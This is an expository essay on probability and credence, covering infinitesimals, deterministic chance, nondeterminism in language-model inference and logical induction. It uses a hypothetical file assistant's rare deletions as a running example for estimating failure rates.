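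Parker also defends a separate argument from symmetry that does not need an endless series of tosses. Mark a point on the edge of a round board, then another point one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on for ever. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians equals a whole number of full turns. Let C₀ be the set of all the marks and C₁ the same set without the first mark. Rotating C₀ by one radian gives exactly C₁. If a process picks a point on the edge at random and favours no direction, the two sets must have the same probability. But adding up gives

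P(C₀) = P(first mark) + P(C₁),

so the first mark has probability 0, whether or not infinitesimals are available. Howson's objection to Williamson does not apply here, since one set is simply a rotation of the other. The weak point is the assumption of perfect symmetry. Parker concedes that real dart throws presumably lack it and that no standard physical principle guarantees a process that has it. What the argument establishes is that anyone who insists on regularity must call such a process impossible.

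### Easwaran's case against infinitesimal credences

Easwaran objects that using hyperreal numbers introduces distinctions that people's credences do not contain. Suppose a second fair coin is also tossed endlessly, starting at the moment of the first coin's second toss. The first coin is more likely to land heads on every toss from the second onwards than to land heads on every toss. The second coin always landing heads seems neither more nor less likely than either of these events. Numbers cannot represent these judgements, because the first two events would need different numbers, and the third event's number cannot equal both.

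It is also unclear which infinitesimal probability the run of heads should have. In a hyperreal system, we can describe a run of N tosses where N is infinitely large. The probability that they all land heads is the infinitesimal 1/2^N. These N tosses include all the ordinary ones, so the probability of heads on every ordinary toss must be at least 1/2^N. We can choose N to make 1/2^N larger than any given infinitesimal. The probability of all heads on the ordinary tosses would then be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists. Easwaran says this happens because we cannot single out the set of ordinary whole numbers within a hyperreal system. More generally, he argues, a calculation inside such a system never gives an infinitesimal probability to an event that we can describe in ordinary terms.

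A defender could answer that people have infinitesimal credences without calculating them, and Easwaran's last argument addresses this answer. He assumes that a person's credences depend on the physical state of the world and that real numbers can describe that state completely. If credences were hyperreal, some function would have to turn these real numbers into infinitesimals. Proving from the standard axioms of set theory that such a function exists requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the relation between physical states and beliefs is that complex. The defender can reject one of his assumptions, for example by holding that some physical quantities are themselves hyperreal, but according to Easwaran this would need support from physics or the philosophy of mind, not just a wish to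 keep regularity. He does not object to infinitesimals as a mathematical tool.

### Comparing events that both have probability 0

If possible events can have probability 0, we can't always tell from the probabilities alone that a possible event is more likely than an impossible one. Easwaran suggests two ways to rank the possible event higher. The first is to call A more likely than B if either P(A) is greater than P(B) or B is a proper subset of A. An impossible event is the empty set, which is a proper subset of every other set, so every possible event counts as more likely. The second is to compare the probabilities of A and B given that at least one of them happens. If A is possible and B is impossible, these probabilities are 1 and 0.

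Suggestions of this kind conflict with other plausible views, as Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows. The result concerns four claims about arbitrary events A and B:

1. Rational credences are real numbers.
2. A rational agent is more confident in A than in B if and only if the appropriate set-theoretic relations hold between the events, or the appropriate inequalities hold between the agent's numerical credences (conditional or not), or both.
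3. If a rational agent's conditional credence in A is greater than their conditional credence in B (in Easwaran's version, both given "A or B"), the agent is more confident in A than in B.
4. For a lottery over the natural numbers, we can specify two different orderings of the events, each of which matches the comparative confidence of some rational agent.

Thong proves that the four are jointly inconsistent. Various authors have defended versions of the first three, and Thong considers the fourth at least plausible. *An Infinite Lottery Paradox* (Norton and Parker 2021) gives an example of how likelihood orderings in such a lottery can conflict. A multiple of four seems less likely to win than an even number, since only some even numbers are multiples of four. But doubling every even number gives exactly the multiples of four, so the two sets match one to one and can also seem equally likely.

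Rejecting the first claim allows infinitesimals again. If the second is rejected, a person's comparative confidence can include something that neither credences nor relations between sets capture. Someone who rejects the fourth has to explain why at least one of the two orderings is irrational. Giving up regularity therefore does not by itself settle how to compare events of probability 0.

### De Canson's norm of humility

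De Canson replaces regularity with a weaker norm called *humility*. It forbids credences of 0 and 1 in statements about what a person has not observed, but allows them in statements that reasoning alone can settle and in the person's own evidence. Under humility, a developer who has watched all 10,000 tests may be certain that they contained no deletion, but not that the next billion tasks will contain none. Shimony's version of regularity forbids being certain of either.

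In de Canson's formula, the exception for evidence covers only the evidence statements themselves. It must also cover whatever they imply or rule out, because a person who is certain of E cannot consistently doubt "E or F" or give any credence to "not E". With that extension, humility comes close to Lindley's version of Cromwell's rule, which allows p(A | B) = 1 when A follows logically from B.

De Canson argues for humility without appealing to bets. In de Canson's view, inquiry aims to find out what is true, and a person who gives credence 1 to a statement about the unobserved treats a question as settled when neither reasoning nor observation has settled it. The dart is not a counterexample, because de Canson applies this norm of humility only where a person considers finitely many statements, as real people do.

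### Finite inputs and continuous failure rates

The dart problem also doesn't arise for the outputs of a trained model. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 1,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is then finite, at about 10^5,000. If all of them are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10^-5,000, and these probabilities add up to 1. (Ordinary software would round each one to 0, because the smallest positive number in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^-324.) A deterministic model either deletes a file or doesn't on each input, so the number of possible patterns of behaviour is also finite, and a developer can give each of them a positive credence. A developer who gives credence 0 to "the assistant deletes a file on this input" therefore needs a reason other than an infinite number of possibilities, such as a proof.

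Credences of 0 arise again when the unknown is a continuous quantity such as the failure rate p. The earlier example allowed only two rates and gave each a credence of 0.5. A developer who considers every rate from 0 to 1 possible might spread their credence evenly over that range. The credence that p lies between two values is then the distance between them, for example 0.01 for a rate between 0.01 and 0.02. As with the points on the dartboard, each single value has credence 0, including a failure rate of exactly 0. The developer still considers a perfect assistant possible, but test results without a deletion can only move credence towards rates near 0 and never raise the credence in exactly 0.

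To avoid this, the developer can reserve some credence for a rate of exactly 0 before testing, as the physicist might for an exponent of exactly 2. The continuous scale is an approximation anyway. If a deterministic model receives one of N equally likely inputs, its failure rate is the number of inputs that lead to a deletion divided by N. The rate can therefore take only N + 1 values, and the developer can give each a positive credence. When a developer calculates a credence of 0 for "the assistant never deletes a file unasked", it is because they chose a smooth prior.

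## If a model is deterministic, must the probability be 0 or 1?

The probability need not be 0 or 1 unless the person assigning it already knows what the model will do. The argument for 0 or 1 is that a trained model is deterministic, so no other probability can be correct. A model is deterministic under controlled conditions, but the service that people use often is not. Even when the model is deterministic, it does not follow that other probabilities are incorrect.

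### From scores to probabilities

Engineers call the scores that a language model computes for possible next tokens *logits*. To choose a token at random, the software first turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If the vocabulary has K tokens, z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the *temperature*, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

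Here exp(x) means e^x, which is positive for every real number x. Every token therefore has a positive probability at any temperature above 0, however low its score.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that chooses between four actions with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, each action is a single token.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
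|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature T. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order is 33 times as likely as denying the request, but at 0.5 it is about 1,100 times as likely.

A command consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Under plain softmax sampling, the file assistant therefore has a positive probability of writing a delete command on every input. We can learn little about the risk from this, because the probability can be of any size. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.001, the command has a probability of 10^-30, and nobody will ever see it. But if the first token has a probability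 of one in a million and the model then almost always completes the command, the assistant would write about 1,000 delete commands over a billion tasks.

Many services sample from only the most likely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token a probability of exactly 0 and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. A token excluded at one step can still be available at the next, because the model computes new logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding also gives a token a probability of 0 if its logit is more than about 104 × T below the highest one. This is rare at a temperature of 1 but common at 0.1, where a gap of 10.4 is enough.

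### Greedy decoding and fixed seeds

As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1 if there is no tie. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by zero. Software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy sampling, also called *greedy decoding*. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, it applies a fixed rule, such as taking the first one in the vocabulary.

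Sampling can be repeatable too. The software lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number u in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839, and asking for clarification covers 0.839 to 0.981. If u is 0.9, the agent asks for clarification. A pseudo-random generator produces u, and it repeats the same series of numbers when it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe the output as a draw from a distribution until the generator's state is fixed. After that, they describe it as a function of the weights, the input, the settings and the generator's state, provided that the arithmetic also comes out the same each time.

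### Why identical requests can get different answers

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each addition. This makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds that to 1,000, and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

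*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows the same effect with actual floating-point numbers. Its program added up eight numbers whose exact sum is 0, repeated this 10,000 times with the numbers shuffled each time, and got 102 different results, all extremely close to 0. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each logit. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and if that changes the chosen token, every later token depends on a different text.

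It is less obvious why the order would change between two identical requests. One common explanation, given by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, is that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical to the last bit. It also points out that the routines language models normally use to generate text do not depend on which calculation finishes first.

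According to the post, the main cause is *batching*. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each of the GPU's processing units can do a whole sum. With a small batch, some units would be idle, so the software splits a sum between several units and then adds up the parts, which changes the order of addition. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests gives the same answers, but users do not control who else is using it, so they can get different answers to the same request.

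Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds for 1,000 requests and the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built a deterministic mode on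 these routines.

### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit numbers in the common BF16 format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was 0. In one case where two runs diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

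Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often such reversals happen at a single step. They ran a small model on the same texts both alone and in a batch of 32. Its preferred next token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. A low rate per token still adds up over a long answer. In another experiment, 53.8% of the answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. Further training that widened the gap between the top two logits reduced this share to 38.1%.

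They also found that the effect can disappear at some combinations of text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's logit gaps were the same at every batch size tested. With 384 tokens, about half of them changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none changed at 32. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

Caching can also make a model respond differently to the same request. An assistant that works in many steps sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step, and servers usually save time by *caching*, or reusing, their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test of this practice on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model used tools. The researchers sent one request at a time to rule out any effect of batching. Repeated runs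 matched in every token without caching, but with it, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the model's answers were again identical from run to run, so the request and the state of the cache together determined the output.

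On single-turn mathematics problems in the same study, caching made some answers right and others wrong, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. Numerical variation may therefore have a larger effect on which tasks fail than on the failure rate, although the study did not measure rare harmful actions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that variation in token probabilities is significant between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1. However, even a tiny absolute change can matter for rare actions, since an increase from one in a billion to two in a billion doubles the expected number of deletions.

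Outside users can observe some of this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned varying token probabilities for the same one-letter prompt, "x", over two weeks.

Even under greedy decoding, the same weights and input can produce different outputs, because the output also depends on the batch, the cache, the hardware and anything else that affects the arithmetic. A developer who wants tests to represent real use therefore has to run them under similar conditions. With enough control over the server, a developer can also make the model strictly deterministic, and the argument that the probability must be 0 or 1 looks strongest for such a model.

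### The "1 or 0" dispute in software engineering

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software long before language models. Mechanical parts fail at a certain rate because of corrosion, fatigue or manufacturing flaws, but software does not wear out. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that the reliability of a piece of software should therefore be given as "either a '1' or a '0'". IEC 61508, a general industry standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts statistical estimates of software reliability, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, gives no credit for them.

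Ladkin and Littlewood had already replied to this kind of argument in 2016, in a paper that Daniels and Tudor quote. They agreed that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly. But nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so its failures form a random process. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, put this in mathematical form. Let f(i) be 1 if the program succeeds on input i and 0 if it fails. If inputs arrive with known frequencies, the failure rate is the sum of the frequencies of all inputs with f(i) = 0. This rate can be anything between 0 and 1, even though each f(i) is either 0 or 1.

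The answer "1 or 0" is correct for a different question, whether the program is free of faults. A program that fails on one use in ten and a program that fails on one in a billion would both get a 0. Someone choosing which one to install needs to know their failure rates.

Daniels and Tudor have a better argument against the way engineers estimate these rates. The usual statistics treat each run of a program as an independent trial with the same probability of success, but a program can fail after a long clean record that gave no warning. Suppose a program counts its own runs and gives a wrong output whenever the counter, which can hold 65,536 values, returns to zero. The first 65,535 runs succeed and the next one fails. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

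These examples do not make the probability 0 or 1. Over many cycles, the first program fails on 1 run in 65,536, so that is the probability of failure for anyone who uses it at a random point in a cycle. Consecutive runs from a fresh start do not measure this rate, because they are not random draws from the cycle. The same problem can affect the file assistant. Its weights stay the same from task to task, but it may keep notes from earlier sessions, and the user's disk fills up. If all 10,000 test tasks began with an empty memory and lasted a few minutes, they provide little evidence about what the assistant does after a month of work.

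### Deterministic but unpredictable

Ladkin and colleagues define a program as deterministic if its starting state and inputs determine every later state. It is predictable only if someone can work out its result in advance with the resources they have. A pseudo-random generator is deterministic, but its designers intend that nobody can predict its next output without running it or doing an impractical amount of computation.

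Their other example is a short loop. It starts with x = 0.534 and repeatedly replaces x by λ(1 − x²) − 1, where λ is a constant. At the end, it sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. For λ = 2, the rule simplifies to

x ← 1 − 2x².

The first few values are 0.534, 0.430, 0.631, 0.204 and 0.916. Later values are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. If x is written as the cosine of an angle, the rule doubles the angle and then reverses the sign of the cosine, so it also doubles any error in the angle. An error of one part in 10^16, about the precision of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, grows as large as the angle itself after a little over 50 steps. After 1,000 steps, two computers that round differently can produce different values of y, although each produces the same value every time.

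On a given computer, y is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1 after the loop runs for 1,000 steps. But for nearly all starting points, the exact rule produces values below 0.5 two thirds of the time in the long run. Before running the loop, a person who knows this and nothing more specific about step 1,000 can reasonably have a credence of about 2/3 that y will be 1, whereas they would have to guess in order to choose between a credence of 0 and a credence of 1.

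This kind of uncertainty does not require complexity. Ladkin and colleagues also describe a game in which people guess how many orange sweets are in a jar. The players can give each possible number a credence, even though the actual number is already settled and nobody has to predict anything.

### Chance in a deterministic world

The examples so far concern credences and frequencies. A defender of 0 and 1 could accept all of them and still claim that a deterministic model has no *chances* other than 0 and 1, where a chance is a probability that belongs to the physical process itself. David Lewis held this view. In a postscript to his essay *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), quoted by the philosopher Barry Loewer, he wrote that a deterministic world contains only chances of zero and one, and that if a world merely has "deterministic enclaves", then "there are no chances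 in those enclaves". By this standard, a strictly deterministic model is such an enclave even if the physics of the world around it is random.

Lewis's reason comes from his view that the chance of an event at a given time depends on the history of the world up to then and on the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, that history and the laws together settle whether the event happens.

*Deterministic Chance?* (Schaffer, 2007) defends the same conclusion. Schaffer argues that to count as a chance, a number must fit certain connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation, and that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 does so. Possibility is the simplest example. If a deletion has a 1% chance given everything that has happened so far, then the same history should be able to continue either with or without a deletion. Deterministic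 laws allow only one of these continuations.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, disagrees. Sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws, and could have them even in a deterministic world. Glynn argues that these probabilities do what chances are supposed to do, and so should count as chances instead of mere credences. They don't conflict with the chances of 0 and 1 in fundamental physics, because a chance is relative to a level of description. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, adds that such chances seem to be everywhere in casinos, statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory, and that the rest of Lewis's philosophy would be better if it allowed them.

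The two sides differ over how much of the history to hold fixed. Ladkin and colleagues describe a robot that throws a die in a closed room. Given the exact position, speed and spin of the die and the movement of the air, the laws of mechanics determine which face comes up. If we specify only ranges for these quantities, any face can come up, and if the ranges are wide enough, each has a probability of 1/6. Similarly, the file assistant's weights and the exact text of a request determine whether it deletes a file. But the description "a user asks the assistant to tidy up a folder" fits many texts, and some may lead to a deletion while others do not. Schaffer and Lewis assign chances only given the complete description, while Glynn also allows chances given the coarser one.

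*A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* defends chances between 0 and 1 in deterministic worlds. Opponents of this view would say that the chance of heads is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not. That is true of every coin toss in a deterministic world, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to bet before the coin lands. We don't have to decide between the two views to answer the question about credences.

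### From chance to credence

Suppose Lewis is right, and let A be the statement that the assistant deletes a file on a particular input. A developer who accepts Lewis's view is certain that the chance of A is either 0 or 1. Credences should follow known chances, so the developer's credence in A should be 1 on the assumption that its chance is 1, and 0 on the assumption that its chance is 0. Splitting the credence into these two cases gives

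credence in A = 1 × (credence that the chance is 1) + 0 × (credence that the chance is 0)
= credence that the chance is 1.

The axioms allow this credence to be any number from 0 to 1. If the developer thinks there is a 1% probability that this input is one of those that lead to a deletion, their credence in A is 1%.

The argument for 0 or 1 fails at this point because its premise, "It is certain that the chance is 0 or 1", does not imply its conclusion, "Either it is certain that the chance is 0, or it is certain that the chance is 1". The number of orange sweets in the jar is certainly either even or odd, but a player who has not counted them is not certain which.

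A credence of 1% then describes the developer and not the model, but the number is not arbitrary. Suppose the developer has a credence of 1% in a deletion on each of 1,000 different inputs. The developer expects about ten deletions in total and can run the inputs to check. To predict the same total, a colleague who may use only 0 and 1 would have to name the ten inputs in advance. If the colleague cannot do so and assigns 0 to every input, the colleague is predicting no deletions.

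### Where probability enters

For a developer who wants to state a probability before release, there are five places where uncertainty about a deletion can come from.

| Source | What is uncertain | What removes the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which tasks users will submit | Seeing the exact input, once it arrives |
| Sampling | Which tokens the software will draw | Knowing the state of the pseudo-random generator, or using greedy decoding |
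| Numerical and hardware variation | Batch sizes, the cache, the type of GPU, faults in the machine | Recording all these conditions or making the output independent of them; neither rules out future hardware faults |
| The training run | Which weights training will produce | Finishing the training |
| The observer's ignorance | What the model does on an input when all the conditions are known | Running the model or proving what it will do |

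The behaviour of an assistant that uses tools also depends on sources such as web pages and databases. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not keep these sources from changing. In the table, such changes count as changes to the inputs, because the model receives whatever its tools return.

Randomness in the training run matters only for some questions. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. Some methods also switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, a technique called *dropout*. Thinking Machines Lab mentions that one common routine for computing how to adjust the weights adds numbers in whatever order the GPU finishes them. Repeating a training run can therefore produce a different model. Before training, a developer can ask how likely the method is to produce a model that deletes files. Once the weights exist,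 this randomness is over, and the developer is uncertain only because they don't know what these particular weights do.

Knowing how the model behaves does not remove uncertainty about its inputs. Suppose the developer knew every input on which the assistant deletes a file and how often users submit each one. The developer would then know the exact failure rate, which could still be one in a million. The probability of a deletion on the next task would also be one in a million, because the developer would not know which task comes next.

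An example shows how the probability changes as a developer learns more. Suppose the assistant deletes files only if it has a particular defect and a folder name contains an unusual character. Before training, the developer has a credence of 0.1 that the model will have this defect. One task in 100 involves such a folder, and on those tasks, sampling from a model with the defect leads to a deletion 2% of the time. The probability of a deletion on the next task is as follows:

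| What the developer knows | Probability of a deletion |
|---|---|
| Only the training method | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 |
| Also that the trained model has the defect | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 |
| Also that the next task involves such a folder | 0.02 |
| Also the seed and the state of the server, but not the result | 0.02 |
| Also the result of running the model under these conditions | 0 or 1 |

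Each of the earlier numbers is the average of the probabilities the developer could have after learning the next fact, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It is not a failed attempt to give 0 or 1. For example, 0.0002 is the average of 0.02, for the one task in 100 with such a folder, and 0 for the other 99. New facts can also lower the probability. An ordinary folder name would have lowered it to 0, and even when the name is unusual, the result of the run does so 98% of the time.

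Before release, the developer can test whether the model has the defect and can use data from earlier products to learn how common such folders are. The last three rows of the table contain facts about one particular task, and the developer cannot know them before a user submits that task.

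## Can someone who has the model's weights still be uncertain about its output?

A developer can have a complete copy of a model's weights and still not know what the model will do on a given input, because finding out takes a calculation that nobody has done yet. But the ordinary axioms of probability require anyone who knows the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic to be certain of the output as well.

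### The output as a mathematical statement

Suppose the developer knows the file assistant's weights, the exact text of one input, that the software uses greedy sampling, and how the computer does its arithmetic, including how it rounds and in what order it adds. Let B be all of this information, and let A be the statement that the assistant's output is a command to delete a file. Computing the output from B takes only multiplications, additions and comparisons, so A is either mathematically true or mathematically false, just as "317 × 289 = 91,613" is.

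If A is true, it follows from B, so P(A and B) = P(B) and, by the definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = 1. If A is false, the same reasoning gives 0. Cromwell's rule does not apply here, because Lindley made an exception for logical consequences. A developer who knows B and has a credence of 0.01 in A therefore violates the axioms of probability.

Distinguishing chance from credence does not allow for uncertainty either. The claim "the chance of a deletion is 1" also either follows from B or contradicts it, so the axioms require someone who knows B to be certain whether that claim is true.

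To know which output to assign a probability of 1, a developer who has the model's weights would still have to do the calculation. A language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce each token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. A person doing one operation per second would need about 500 years to calculate the first token. A computer can do it in a fraction of a second, but the developer can still be uncertain about the output until someone runs the model.

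*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the output of a computer running a known program. If the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the observer has *empirical uncertainty*, which only observation can remove. If the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the observer has not worked that out, they have *logical uncertainty*, which they can reduce just by thinking or calculating. Before release, the developer of the file assistant has both kinds, since they do not know which tasks users will submit or what the assistant would do on most of them.

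### Logical omniscience

A person is *logically omniscient* if they are certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what they know. The probability axioms require this because they imply that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because anything implies a mathematical truth. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

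A computer can find that digit easily, but other digits are too distant to compute. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π and expects readers to answer with a probability of about 1/10. The digit is fixed and involves no chance, but 1/10 is still a sensible credence, because each numeral makes up about a tenth of the digits calculated so far and nobody knows a shortcut to the distant ones. Someone who was almost sure, without any reason, that the digit was a 9 would be making a mistake even if it turned out to be a 9.

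Some philosophers require ideally rational people to be logically omniscient, and regard a credence of 1/10 in a digit as a forgivable shortcoming. But no real person meets this ideal, and it does not explain why 1/10 is a better credence than 9/10 for someone who cannot calculate the digit. A developer choosing between credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 that the model will delete something needs a standard that applies before the model's output is calculated.

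### Good and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules of consistency for people with limited time to reason. In later work on computer chess, he used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone. The rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, but a player's credence that White can may change during an hour of analysis without new evidence about the board.

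In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking questioned the betting argument for the axioms of probability. Suppose someone charges ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the seller is bound to lose 90 cents, so this counts as a Dutch book. But the buyer has to know the digit to exploit the seller deliberately. If being open to a Dutch book makes a person irrational, then people are irrational whenever someone else has done a calculation that they haven't.

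Hacking's remedy was to require people to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is one. Before running the model, the developer has not ruled out either outcome, so they may assign a credence of 0.01 to a deletion and 0.99 to no deletion. Once they have run it and know the result, they must assign 1 to the outcome that occurred and 0 to the other.

This allows logical uncertainty, but it is too permissive. Credences of 0.99 in a deletion and 0.01 in its absence pass the same test, as does near-certainty that the 10^100th digit is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals relax the axioms until someone finds a proof but don't specify which probabilities a person should have in the meantime.

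### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial answer called *logical induction*. It also starts from bets, but it only requires protection against opponents with limited computing power.

Imagine a market in which people can buy shares in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on a given day represents a reasoner's credence on that day, so a price of 10 cents means a credence of 0.1. Each day n goes as follows:

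1. A *deductive process* extends a list of proven statements. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each trader submits a strategy, which specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices.
3. The market sets its prices, and the trades go through.

A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The time allowed therefore increases every day, but too slowly to keep up with calculations whose length grows exponentially.

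Because some statements are still open, the market values a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the statements proven so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars by then. Each share is now worth a dollar, and every later purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents.

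A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for five dollars in total. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars, even if nobody finds out which one is true.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, says that no such strategy "with finite risk tolerance" may earn unbounded profits. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

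It is not obvious that such prices exist. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would then profit by buying it below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a strategy change only gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between.

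The algorithm uses this fact to set prices. It works through all efficiently computable traders, adding more every day, gives them limited budgets, and merges their orders into those of a single large trader. Then it searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most a tiny amount. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too. These prices prevent that, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

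### What the prices do

The criterion forces prices to settle. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying a share at 40 and selling it at 60. In the long run, the price of every statement provable from the axioms approaches 1, and the price of every refutable one approaches 0.

A logical inductor's probabilities can also become accurate before a proof is available. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any one input proves that the output for that input is one of the three. After enough runs, a logical inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that the next output will be 0, 1 or 2, long before that run finishes. It also learns that the probabilities of the three outputs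 should add up to about 1, even if it cannot predict which one will occur.

When a series of statements is true or false in no pattern that an efficient trader could use, their prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict a certain series of very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits in the series. Each of these prices eventually moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process reaches the digit.

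The same reasoning applies to the file assistant if we imagine it accepts inputs of any length, so that the list of inputs never ends. Suppose 1% of the inputs contain an unusual folder name, and the assistant deletes a file on 2% of those and on no others. It then deletes a file on 0.02% of all inputs. If every share in "the assistant deletes a file on this input" cost 0.02 cents, a trader could buy only the shares for inputs with unusual folder names. These would pay 2 cents on average, a hundred times their price. To prevent this, the prices must approach 0 for inputs without an unusual folder name. For inputs with one, they must approach 2 cents, provided that no efficient method can better predict which of these inputs lead to a deletion.

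Logical induction therefore supports a rule that people already use. When they can't calculate an answer, they use the frequency among similar statements, and they separate the cases if a pattern is easy to find. This is why one in ten is a better credence than nine in ten that the distant digit is a 9. At nine in ten, shares in "this digit is not a 9" would sell for 10 cents, and a trader that bought them for digit after digit would collect a dollar nine times out of ten.

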